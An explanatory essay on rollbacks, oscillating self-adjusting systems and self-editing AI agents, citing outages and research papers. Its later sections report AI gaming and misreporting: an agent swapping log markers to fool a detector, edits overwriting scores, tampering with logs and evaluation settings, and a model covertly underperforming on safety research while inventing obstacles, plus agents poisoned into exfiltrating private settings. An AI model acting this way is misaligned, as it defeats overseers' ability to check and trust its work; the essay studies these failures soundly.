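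The first stage has to last long enough for a fault to appear. Suppose a bad patch breaks one request in 100,000, and the servers in the first stage handle 10,000 requests an hour. The chance of seeing at least one failure within $t$ hours is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000t}$$

The chance of seeing at least one failure is about 10% after one hour and 91% after a day. A single failure could still go unnoticed among ordinary errors, so the operator may need to wait longer. But waiting longer won't expose a fault that depends on conditions the first stage never meets. Microsoft's July fix ran worldwide for over three months before a particular combination of load and capacity exposed its fault.

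Woodruff points out that staged release, rollback and switches for disabling new features were all useless by then. Engineers can usually suspect a change they made ten minutes ago, but after three months they first have to work out which of many changes caused the problem, and newer software may depend on that change.

Changes seem to start most large outages. Woodruff cites a tracker by The Control Plane that lists 63 significant outages since 2020 at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare, the vast majority of which began with a change. This doesn't mean the average change is dangerous, because these companies make many changes and the tracker includes only those that led to significant outages.

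Woodruff doesn't report how many of the 63 outages ended with a rollback. That figure would probably understate how well rollback works, because an incident is unlikely to appear on a list of significant outages if an operator reverses the bad change within two minutes. A fairer measure would be the share of all harmful changes that a rollback stopped before they did serious damage.

The figures for AI-written code have a similar weakness. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of such code. This figure counts organisations rather than changes, so a company that had one outage in 10,000 changes counts the same as one that had an outage every week. Woodruff also cites a Faros AI study of about 22,000 developers, which found that incidents per code change had more than tripled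 on teams that used AI heavily. That is closer to the rate we need, but Woodruff also says that AI-assisted changes are often several times larger, which may explain some of the increase.

### What a rollback can't restore

Restoring an old program doesn't restore the data that the new one deleted or altered. An operator can restore the data from a backup, but this discards every legitimate change made since then. Suppose a shop takes 500 orders an hour and discovers after six hours that a patch has been corrupting customers' addresses. Restoring the database from just before the patch would lose 3,000 orders, while keeping the current one would require somebody to find and correct the damaged addresses. Both options get worse the longer the fault goes unnoticed.

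A recovery period avoids much of this problem for deletions. Abdelwahab recommends that designers "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Under Railway's new rule, a customer who deletes the wrong volume has 48 hours to notice. That is long enough when a booking system stops working, but may be too short for records that a company reads only at the end of the month.

Messages are harder to take back because they leave the operator's control. If a faulty billing program sends 10,000 wrong invoices, a rollback prevents the next batch, but customers may already have paid the first. The AWS outage had a mild version of this problem because computers that had looked up DynamoDB's address kept a temporary copy of the answer. After engineers restored the records at 2:25 a.m., it took up to 15 minutes for those copies to expire and for all customers to reconnect.

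A fault can also disable the tools that engineers need to repair it. During the AWS outage, engineers had to restore key internal tools before they could make further progress. Customers also could not open or update support cases for almost three hours. The support centre had switched to another region as planned, but a component that supplied account details began returning invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the centre to bypass that component if its responses failed, but not if they contained wrong information.

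Backups can fail in a similar way if the command that deletes the data can also delete them. In the PocketOS case, the backups disappeared from Railway's website along with the database, although Railway could still recover the data. Railway now delays deleting backups too. AWS is building tests for recovering EC2's leases, the step its engineers had no established procedure for.

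## Why do self-adjusting systems swing back and forth?

A rollback is itself a change, so a system that can install and withdraw changes may keep doing both. This repeated change and reversal, which never settles on a stable state, is called oscillation. Each step can look sensible on its own. One engineer told Weyns and colleagues that "a sequence of perfectly acceptable self-adaptive automatic actions" can lead to an outage worse than the original fault.

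### Acting on old measurements

Suppose a cloud service has ten servers too few. An autoscaler, the program that adds and removes servers, measures the shortage every minute, but each measurement reaches it a minute late. Let $e(t)$ be the shortage at minute $t$, with a negative value meaning too many servers, and let $k$ be the share of the measured shortage that the autoscaler corrects at each step. Then

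$$e(t+1) = e(t) - k\,e(t-1)$$

Suppose the service is ten servers short for the first two minutes and $k = 1$, so the autoscaler tries to correct the whole shortage at once. It adds ten servers, which is enough. But the next measurement still shows the old shortage, so it adds ten more, and now there are ten too many. After a minute's pause it removes ten, then removes another ten because the measurement still shows the old surplus. The service is ten servers short again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

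| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.1$ | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| $k = 0.25$ | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $k = 0.5$ | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $k = 1$ | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| $k = 1.2$ | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 |

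To find the general rule, try a solution of the form $e(t) = r^t$. This gives $r^2 - r + k = 0$, so

$$r = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4k}}{2}$$

For $k$ up to 0.25, both values of $r$ are real numbers between 0 and 1, so the shortage shrinks to zero without overshooting. Above 0.25, the square root is of a negative number, so the shortage oscillates, and the size of its swings is multiplied by $\sqrt{k}$ every minute. The swings die away if $k$ is below 1, stay the same size if $k$ is exactly 1, and grow if $k$ is above 1, which makes the loop unstable.

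The delay causes these low limits. With up-to-date measurements, $k = 1$ would remove the whole shortage in one step, oscillation would begin only above 1, and instability only above 2. If the measurements are two minutes late, the limits fall to about 0.15 and 0.62. One engineer in the survey by Weyns and colleagues complained that autoscaling is "often too slow or triggered too late". If late measurements caused the slowness, making each correction larger to speed up the response would bring the loop closer to instability.

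Control engineers judge a loop by four properties:

- Stability is whether the swings die away. In the table, they grow when $k$ is 1.2.
- Accuracy is how close the system ends up to its target. If the measurement always overstates the shortage by five, the loop settles smoothly with five servers too many.
- Settling time is how long the system takes to get close to its final state and stay there. To stay within one server of the target, the loop needs until minute 7 with $k = 0.25$ and until minute 21 with $k = 0.1$.
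- Overshoot is how far the system goes past its target. With $k = 0.5$ the service briefly has 2.5 servers too many.

Improving one property often makes another worse, though a little overshoot can be worth accepting. With $k = 0.3$, the loop settles by minute 5 and overshoots by only about a tenth of a server.

This arithmetic works because the number of servers is a quantity, so an autoscaler can correct a quarter of a shortage. A bug fix can't be divided this way, and Vogel and Giese (2014), in *Model-Driven Engineering of Self-Adaptive Software with EUREMA*, point out that engineers can't apply control theory directly when a system changes its own structure.

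### Thresholds and competing loops

A loop can oscillate even when its measurements arrive on time. Many systems act when a measurement crosses a threshold. *Design Patterns for Self Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Abuseta and Swesi, 2015) gives the example of a server's processor load going above 50%. If the true value is close to the threshold, small measurement errors can trigger a change and then reverse it.

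Suppose a program moves traffic to a backup route when the main route's delay is above 100 milliseconds, and moves it back when the delay is below 100. It measures the delay once a minute, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 4 milliseconds. If the true delay stays at 100, each reading is equally likely to be above or below 100, so the program switches routes about 30 times an hour although nothing has changed.

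An engineer in the industry survey described a rule of this kind. The system added capacity whenever any job was waiting in a queue and removed capacity whenever the queue was empty. The engineer didn't report any trouble with it, but a single small job could make the system add capacity and then immediately remove it.

Two loops with different goals can undo each other's changes even if neither would oscillate alone. *A Language for Feedback Loops in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Vogel and Giese, 2012) discusses a system with one loop that repairs failures and another that improves performance. A repair may slow the system down, and a change that speeds it up may cause a failure. Suppose a repair loop starts a spare copy of a service after a crash, and a loop that saves money shuts down anything idle. The spare is idle until the next crash, so the money-saving loop removes it and the repair loop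 puts it back. The fault is hard to find by inspecting either loop alone because each is meeting its own goal.

### One slow service and a mass withdrawal

In round 39 of the 2016 final, Shellphish's Mechanical Phish patched a service called NRFIN_00066. For the next two rounds, the performance scores of all its previously patched services dropped drastically, falling below the level at which it withdrew a patch, so it withdrew all of their patches. Team Shellphish report that this led to downtime and weaker security. Since Mechanical Phish never patched a service again after withdrawing its patch, two rounds of misleading scores left those services unprotected for as long as they stayed in play.

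Team Shellphish call the problem "cross-talk" between measurements and say that two other teams, DeepRed and CodeJitsu, also had it. Price and colleagues describe a similar case in which a team's services shared one machine, and one service used so much processor time that the others appeared to be failing. The slowdown may therefore have been real, and the mistake was to blame each service's own patch for it.

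Price and colleagues describe how three teams' systems reacted to poor availability. They don't name the teams, but Team B closely resembles Shellphish.

| Team | When it patched | Response to poor availability | Result if the patch was broken | Result if the reading was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Generally after signs of a break-in | None, because of a late change to its code | The service stayed down | No loss |
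| B | Nearly every service | Restored the original and never patched it again | One round of downtime, then no protection | The same loss for no benefit |
| C | Half its services, attacked or not | Generally installed a new patch | One round of downtime for each attempt | One round of downtime, or more if the false readings continued |

Team B's rule can't oscillate because it allows only one reversal per service. Team C's rule could in principle keep replacing patches as long as the scores stayed low, though Price and colleagues don't report that it did.

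Waiting longer before withdrawing patches would not clearly have helped Mechanical Phish. If it had required three bad rounds first, it would have kept its patches through the two-round dip, but it would also have left each broken patch in place for two more rounds. It had 10 broken patches during the final, so at 200 points per service per round, the extra wait could have lost it up to 4,000 points. The mass withdrawal affected at most 30 services, the most that could be in play at once, so its downtime lost no more than 6,000 points and probably much less.

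A better rule would have been to withdraw the newest patch first. When many services slow down together just after one change, that change is a more likely cause than many separate faults, and withdrawing the patch to check would have taken one service offline for one round. Unpatched services on the same machine could also have shown whether the slowdown was general, but Mechanical Phish had left few services unpatched.

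An opponent could exploit a rule like Team B's. Price and colleagues write that attacks that left an infinite loop running made it hard for the victim to identify which service was causing poor performance. An attacker who slowed one service this way might cause the defender to withdraw the patches on all the others. Neither account reports anyone doing this on purpose.

### Cloudflare's network kept recovering and failing

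Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 in which its network repeatedly recovered and then failed again. Cloudflare (2025) explains the cause in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or an automated program. The model needs a file listing the request traits to consider. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one rapidly to its whole network because attackers change tactics quickly. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it could handle up to 200.

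At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed its database permissions, and the change reached the database gradually. On the parts that already had the new permissions, the query returned duplicate entries, which pushed the file past the limit of 200 and crashed the software that handles web traffic. Elsewhere the query still produced a good file, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, depending on where the query had run.

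If a share $p$ of the database has the new permissions and the query runs on a random part of it, the chance that two files in a row differ is $2p(1-p)$. This chance peaks at one half when the update is half finished, so the network switches between working and failing about every ten minutes. When the update is complete, every file is bad and the switching stops, as it did on 18 November, when the network began to fail continuously.

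Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack, because the recoveries misled them: internal faults don't usually clear up by themselves. By coincidence, the company's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down. The first errors appeared at 11:28, but engineers weren't confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37. At 14:24 they stopped the automatic production of new files, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the customer dashboard for most of the next hour.

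The program that generated the file didn't respond to the network's failures, so this was not a loop that overcorrected, and smaller corrections would not have helped. Cloudflare had introduced the new permissions gradually, which is normally good practice, but it sent the file that depended on them to the whole network at once. Checking the file before release would have prevented both the crashes and the confusion.

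### What it costs to damp the swings

The simplest remedy for delay is to wait after each change until its effect shows up in the measurements. In the autoscaler example, a wait of one minute makes even $k = 1$ safe. The autoscaler adds ten servers, waits, measures no remaining shortage and stops. But it can't respond to anything new while it waits. If traffic grows by 10% a minute, a five-minute wait means traffic will be 61% higher by the next correction. An autoscaler could instead keep count of the servers it has already ordered and subtract them from the measured shortage. This avoids the wait, but it works only if the servers arrive.

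The usual remedy for a noisy threshold is to use one level to trigger a change and a different level to reverse it. The routing program could leave the main route when the delay exceeds 110 milliseconds and return only when it falls below 90. With the same measurement errors as before, it would switch about once every 2.7 hours instead of 30 times an hour. However, it may stay on the worse route whenever the true difference is small.

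The gap between the two thresholds also has to be wide enough to absorb the effect of the change itself. Suppose an autoscaler adds a server when the average load is above 70% and removes one when it is below 50%. Three servers at 49% load trigger a removal, which leaves two servers at 73.5%, which triggers an addition. This cycle repeats forever, even with perfect measurements and no delay. Preventing it requires a lower threshold under about 47% for three servers and under 35% for two, so the owner pays for servers that are idle much of the time.

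A limit on the rate of change makes the swings smaller but may not stop them. If the autoscaler with $k = 1$ can add or remove at most two servers a minute, the shortage falls to zero at minute 6 instead of minute 2. The autoscaler then swings between two servers too many and two too few, instead of ten in each direction. Swings of that size may be acceptable for servers, but a service that suddenly needs ten more servers has to wait for them.

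When two loops conflict, Vogel and Giese suggest running them in sequence. In one version, the repair loop runs first, from measurement to change, because failures are often more harmful than slow responses. If the repair loop changes anything, the performance loop must measure the system again before it starts, which takes time. This prevents the loops from acting at once, but the performance loop could still undo the repair, and the repair loop could restore it on the next pass.

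In the other version, the two loops share one round of measurement and one round of changes, and only their analysis and planning run in sequence. The performance loop receives the planned repair before it is applied. If it must treat the repair as fixed, repair has priority and the conflict ends, but if it may override the repair, performance has priority. Somebody has to choose between the two goals, and ordering the loops makes that choice explicit. Vogel and Giese note that researchers had settled an earlier case with two competing loops by trial and error.

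Vogel and Giese's repair loop also has a safeguard against trying the same failed repair forever. If more than five runs in a row fail to clear a fault, the loop runs a more thorough analysis, or a second loop above it replaces its repair strategies. The second loop can also make mistakes, and one engineer in the industry survey asked who "watches the watchmen".

Cloudflare's remedies target bad inputs. *Code Orange: Fail Small is complete* (Cloudflare, 2026) reports that most internal configuration changes now go through a staged rollout with automatic rollback. If a server receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last good one. Both measures can delay updates. Settings used to reach 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, which helped engineers block new attacks quickly. Under a staged rollout, the last servers to update wait longer for the new protection, and a server that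 keeps an old file is using out-of-date information about attackers.

Adding safeguards also adds software that can fail. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Cloudflare, 2026) traces another of the company's outages to a regularly running task that removed customers' internet addresses. Staff had previously done this by hand, but the company automated it as part of the same safety programme because it considered manual changes so close to the live system risky.

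### How common is it?

Nobody seems to have counted how often self-adjusting systems oscillate in ordinary use. Of the 184 practitioners who answered the survey by Weyns and colleagues, 100 had worked on self-adaptive systems, and 75 of those had at least sometimes run into difficulties with them. One named "non-converging oscillations" as a risk. Three described changes that came too late or not at all, and four mentioned incorrect settings, including badly chosen thresholds. The survey asked for one or two examples in the respondents' own words, so we can infer little from these counts about how often such problems occur.

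The survey suggests that few companies would detect the problem in advance by analysis. When asked how they came to trust their systems, 58 respondents mentioned extensive testing, 27 monitoring of the live system and 22 human supervision. Only three mentioned verification. Tests can miss an oscillation that depends on real delays and real traffic, and one engineer said that reliable performance tests were difficult outside the live system. Most of the 100 kept people involved in at least some changes. Only 19 said that most of their systems were fully automated, and another said theirs were fully automated until the first incident.

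There is better evidence that coding agents undo their own work. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, analysed about 154,000 runs by 38 language models on four benchmarks. They measured the distance $D$ between the agent's code and the nearest known correct patch. It is 1 when the code contains none of that patch and 0 when it contains all of it. Backtracking is the current distance minus the smallest distance so far:

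$$B(t) = D(t) - \min_{s \le t} D(s)$$

Suppose an agent has written half of a correct patch, so $D$ is 0.5, and then deletes a correct line, which raises $D$ to 0.67. Its backtracking is 0.17 until $D$ starts to fall again. Gupta and colleagues describe runs in which agents alternate between candidate fixes, undo and reapply edits, or write a correct patch and then retract it. They found that backtracking patterns differed between model families even when the models solved similar numbers of tasks.

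This measure can't distinguish oscillation from a sensible change of plan, because an agent that switches from one valid approach to another may temporarily move away from the nearest known patch. The agent also can't use the measure to correct itself, because it would already need to have the right answer.

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why agents fail, using 16,758 runs by seven models. With two of the three agent designs tested, in 60% to 69% of the capable models' failed runs, the agent edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. The most common pattern in these runs was that the agent reached correct code and then overwrote it or kept reworking it. The problem is therefore a major one among failures, but these figures don't show how often an agent that reaches correct code goes on to lose it.

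Some of these reversals may come from wrong measurements, as in 2016. Gupta and colleagues warn that the software connecting a model to its tools may cut a long output short and hide the failed test the model needed to see, or change every matching line when the model meant to change only one. Their version keeps the beginning and end of long outputs and lists the exact changes after each edit. An agent with this information has less reason to redo an edit that already worked.

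The agents in both studies worked on benchmark tasks, not live services. There is much less evidence on agents that operate live services, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how often they reverse their own or one another's changes.

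## What changes when an AI edits the system it runs on?

When one of Mechanical Phish's patches broke a service in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, the system could still withdraw it, because the patch had changed the service, not Mechanical Phish itself. An AI agent that edits the software it runs on lacks that protection. An edit may damage the code it needs to notice a mistake, by measuring errors, or to undo one, by restoring an old version. Another entrant in the contest had this weakness after its makers removed its response to poor availability.

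### Edits to performance, to repair and to the checks

Suppose an agent runs a shop's website, and its own program has three parts: code that handles orders, a routine that restores the previous version, and an hourly test that raises an alarm if more than 1% of orders fail. The damage from a bad edit depends on which part it changes:

- Performance. An edit to the order code makes 5% of orders fail. The test raises the alarm within the hour, and the routine restores the old version.
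- Repair machinery. An edit breaks the restore routine. The shop works as before, so nobody notices until the next fault, when the alarm goes off but the restore fails and a person has to repair the site.
- Checks. An edit raises the alarm threshold from 1% to 10%. The restore routine still works, but nothing triggers it when 5% of orders fail.

A weakened check also affects every later edit. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits, one in ten is bad, and the check catches 90% of the bad ones. On average, one bad edit gets through. If the tenth edit weakens the check so that it catches only half, the average rises to 4.6. Restoring the old check doesn't remove the bad edits already accepted, so somebody has to rerun the old check on everything the agent accepted in the meantime. But some edits to checks are improvements, since tests can be too strict.

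Self-edits may also make an agent harder for people to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a 2026 position paper, argues that an agent free to change how it learns can reach a state where later feedback has little effect. For example, the shop's agent might save a rule to ignore complaints from anyone who hasn't ordered this month. It would then learn nothing from customers who left because of its mistakes.

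The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, guards against bad self-edits by rewriting itself only after its proof searcher has proved that the rewrite will serve the machine's goal. *Goedel Machines* explains that the machine may also rewrite the proof searcher. According to *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), it may even destroy the proof searcher if it has first proved that this is the best thing to do. The guarantee covers only the goal and the facts that the designers wrote down, and nobody has found a practical way to produce such proofs for ordinary software agents.

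### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test score. Their system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. It runs on existing language models, which never change. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to be the parent and a large number of existing offspring makes it less likely, but every agent has some chance.
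2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It discards the rest, because they could not modify themselves again.

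An agent can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. Twice in the main run, an ancestor of the eventual winner scored below its parent, and its descendants then outscored every earlier agent.

The researchers ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified and 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the self-edits and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

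| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Much of the gain came from sensible engineering. The agents gave themselves a tool for replacing one passage of a file instead of the whole file, and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The 50% score may be slightly too high, because the system chose the best of many agents by their scores on those same tasks. But with 200 tasks, the typical chance error is about 3.5 percentage points, so luck explains little of the 30-point gain. The last two rows are better evidence of general improvement, because the agents had never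 worked on those benchmarks.

In a comparison run without the archive, each new agent that could still edit code replaced the one before it. A poor edit made later improvements harder because the damaged agent had to write the next edit. The archive prevented this by keeping earlier agents available as parents. No agent could edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so the system could still return to an earlier agent if one ruined its own ability to make repairs.

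### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to work on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none of them.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program add markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding such imitations, and up to one more for using real tools in all its calls to the model. The researchers ran 150 iterations, testing each agent on three tasks.

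One agent, node 96, averaged 1.67 points out of 2 by legitimate means. Its line of agents had learned to recognise invented tool results and remove them from the text. Another agent, node 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the underlying problem. It had replaced the markers the detector looked for with a different log format, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find.

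The agents could not see the scoring functions while modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that this sort of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see those functions. But even with the functions hidden, the score depended on markers that the agent's own code wrote. Keeping a check out of an agent's reach is not enough if the agent controls the evidence the check uses.

A comment in the edit described the change as a switch to a "structured format", which a reviewer could easily take for tidying up. We can't tell from the edit whether the model meant to defeat the detector. Either way, a system that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have chosen node 114 over node 96.

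### Agents that edit their own improvement procedure

Several successors changed how the search works. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how productive its descendants are, and Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) combines records from different lines of agents, so each new edit draws on more evidence without extra test runs.

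In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further and let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes new edits, which is part of the repair machinery described above. The researchers first let agents improve at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and at designing rewards to train a simulated robot. They then moved the resulting improvement procedures to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and allowed 50 iterations.

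| What they moved to the new task | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The agent that does the task | 0.10 |
| The improvement procedure | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

(Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and each figure is the median of five runs.)

Part of this gain came from learning to answer in the required format, which the starting agent could not do. Still, the original procedure usually failed to achieve even that in 50 attempts. A good edit to the improvement procedure helped with many later edits, including edits for a task the procedure had not been used on before, so a bad edit could presumably do as much harm.

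In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for bad edits in published runs of such systems. A harness is the program, prompts and tools around a language model. They used another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to flag edits that broke rules such as "a stored score must match the score that was measured". Their first example is a two-line edit that overwrites the accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving it.

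The auditor flagged at least one edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations, and the final best agents carried an average of 3.5 flagged edits. In *Hyperagents*, the figures were 73.6% and 5.2. Some of the flagged edits in the final best agents were made in the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100.

These shares may be too high. When Wang and colleagues planted edits in real changes to test the auditor, it found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If one iteration contains ten harmless edits, and each has a 6.3% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm is

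$$1 - 0.937^{10} \approx 48\%$$

The auditor missed a quarter of the planted tampering. It may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary edits than it did on the planted harmless ones, which closely resembled the bad edits. The rules also covered lesser faults, such as incomplete records, and applied regardless of intent. The audit is good evidence that questionable edits persist once an agent has accepted them, but it doesn't show that two thirds of self-edits are attempts to cheat.

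### Safety can decline while performance improves

An agent can also become less safe without editing a check. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They measured it by testing agents before and after the agents updated themselves.

In one experiment, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and saved the strategies that had helped. Before this, it had refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and it produced the harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. The underlying model was the same throughout. Telling the agent to treat the saved strategies as references instead of rules raised refusals only to 66.9%.

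In another experiment, a program called AFlow spent 20 iterations improving the sequence of steps that an agent used for coding. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The improved sequence made three independent attempts at each request and chose the best answer. This looked harmless, but the selection step tended to pick detailed answers, even when the detail made them more dangerous.

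A simple calculation suggests how strong this effect can be. If each attempt is refused with probability 0.363, and the agent refuses a request only when all three attempts are refused, the refusal rate falls to $0.363^3$, or 4.8%. Shao and colleagues observed a similar rate, 5.6%, even though no step in the sequence included an instruction to be less careful. The calculation assumes that refusals are independent, which they probably aren't, since some requests are more obviously harmful than others.

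The decline can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. An operator who approved the agent after 50 good rounds would have had little warning.

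Shao and colleagues also gave agents built on eight models pairs of similar tasks. The agents made a tool for a harmless first task and could reuse it for a second one where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. This shows that such tools are often unsafe, but it doesn't show a decline in safety, because the study didn't compare these agents with agents that wrote a new tool each time.

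In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave the same personal-assistant tasks to two versions of an agent, only one of which could update its instructions, memory or tools. They then switched off updating and tested both. The updated agents completed 47.2% of 720 test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others, but they had 316 safety failures while the others had none.

The zero reflects how the researchers chose the tests. They used a search program to find tasks on which the updated agent failed and the other stayed safe. Each version made 3,435 attempts during the search, and the updated agent failed 32% of them, compared with 24% for the other. This comparison is fairer, although the search was still looking for tasks that would make the updated agent fail.

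Failures were most common when agents had updated their tools. One agent wrote a tool that should have removed private details by default but did so only on request. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that inspected an agent's written reasoning before the agent acted. The monitor caught about 90% of the failures that came from updated instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from updated tools. An agent can use a faulty saved tool without any suspicious reasoning.

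In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of the tasks an agent learns from are malicious. In their example, a user asks an agent to set up a routine that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the standard method. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent sends out the private settings again.

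Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 saved unsafe procedures, and 15 then caused harm in a new session with only innocent requests. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, far more than most agents would face, so the results show that harm can spread to later sessions but not how often it would in normal use. A safeguard that checked procedures both when the agent saved them and when it reused them cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. The safeguard could only delete or narrow procedures, and it removed some steps that later tasks needed, so the agents completed less legitimate work in the new session.

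The language model stayed the same in all the experiments described here, so testing only the model would have missed all of these declines. For the same reason, Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) argues in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that audits should follow changes to the software around a model, even if nobody has retrained the model.

### Agents that work on their own safeguards

In July 2026, OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own research computers, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). METR and Redwood Research found that agents had tried to mislead a scorer and tamper with logs earlier that month, according to Greenblatt's summary of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

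An agent may also weaken a safeguard by doing poor work on it. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra's performance on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it presented the work as research into making models more capable. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without saying that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

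Monitoring needs regular maintenance. In 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal access to a long-running model after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*). It wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. An agent's record on ordinary code might overstate how well it would do this kind of work on its own monitoring.

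An operator would also find it hard to notice a gap like the one in GPT-6 Astra's results. A tester needs about 490 graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 16% one at the usual 5% significance level. At five monitor repairs a week, collecting 490 of them would take nearly two years.

OpenAI associates the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The result doesn't show that agents sabotage their own monitors. Repairing a broken alarm should raise fewer doubts, so the gap might be smaller or absent there. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. But GPT-6 Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and OpenAI has not found the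 exact cause. So an operator can't assume that a new model will maintain its monitoring as carefully as the old one did.

### Self-editing that was logged, bounded and useful

The agents in *Hyperagents* had broad freedom to rewrite themselves, but they worked in isolated environments with no general internet access and strict limits on time and memory. They could not see the final test tasks. In the main experiments, they could not change how the system scored agents or chose parents for new ones. The researchers recorded every prompt, edit and failure, and published the logs.

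Within these limits, the agents made useful changes to their own repair machinery. They started without a way to remember earlier attempts, so they wrote one, along with a program to track their scores. In one run, an agent's accuracy at predicting paper acceptances fell from 61% to 52% within two generations because it had begun to predict acceptance for 94% of papers. In its saved notes, the agent identified the cause as an over-correction in an earlier edit. Three minutes later, it recorded a new prompt with explicit grounds for rejection.

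Wang and colleagues were able to flag many edits in this same system because its logs were public. Some of those edits may have distorted the agents' records, but false records alone can't explain the main gains, which also appeared on test tasks the agents had never seen. On those tasks, the agents' median accuracy at predicting acceptances was 71%, versus 59% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task by hand. With only five runs of each, the difference was not statistically significant, so the procedure the agents wrote did about as well as the human one.

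*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lets the agent edit its harness, but a fixed check rejects edits to anything else, and a separate scan looks for cheating in the test runs. The agent can't modify the check or the scan. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the whole harness is ordinary source code, so people can inspect an edit before the new agent does any work. Inspection can reveal a missing marker or a changed threshold, but it can't show that the agent has become more capable.

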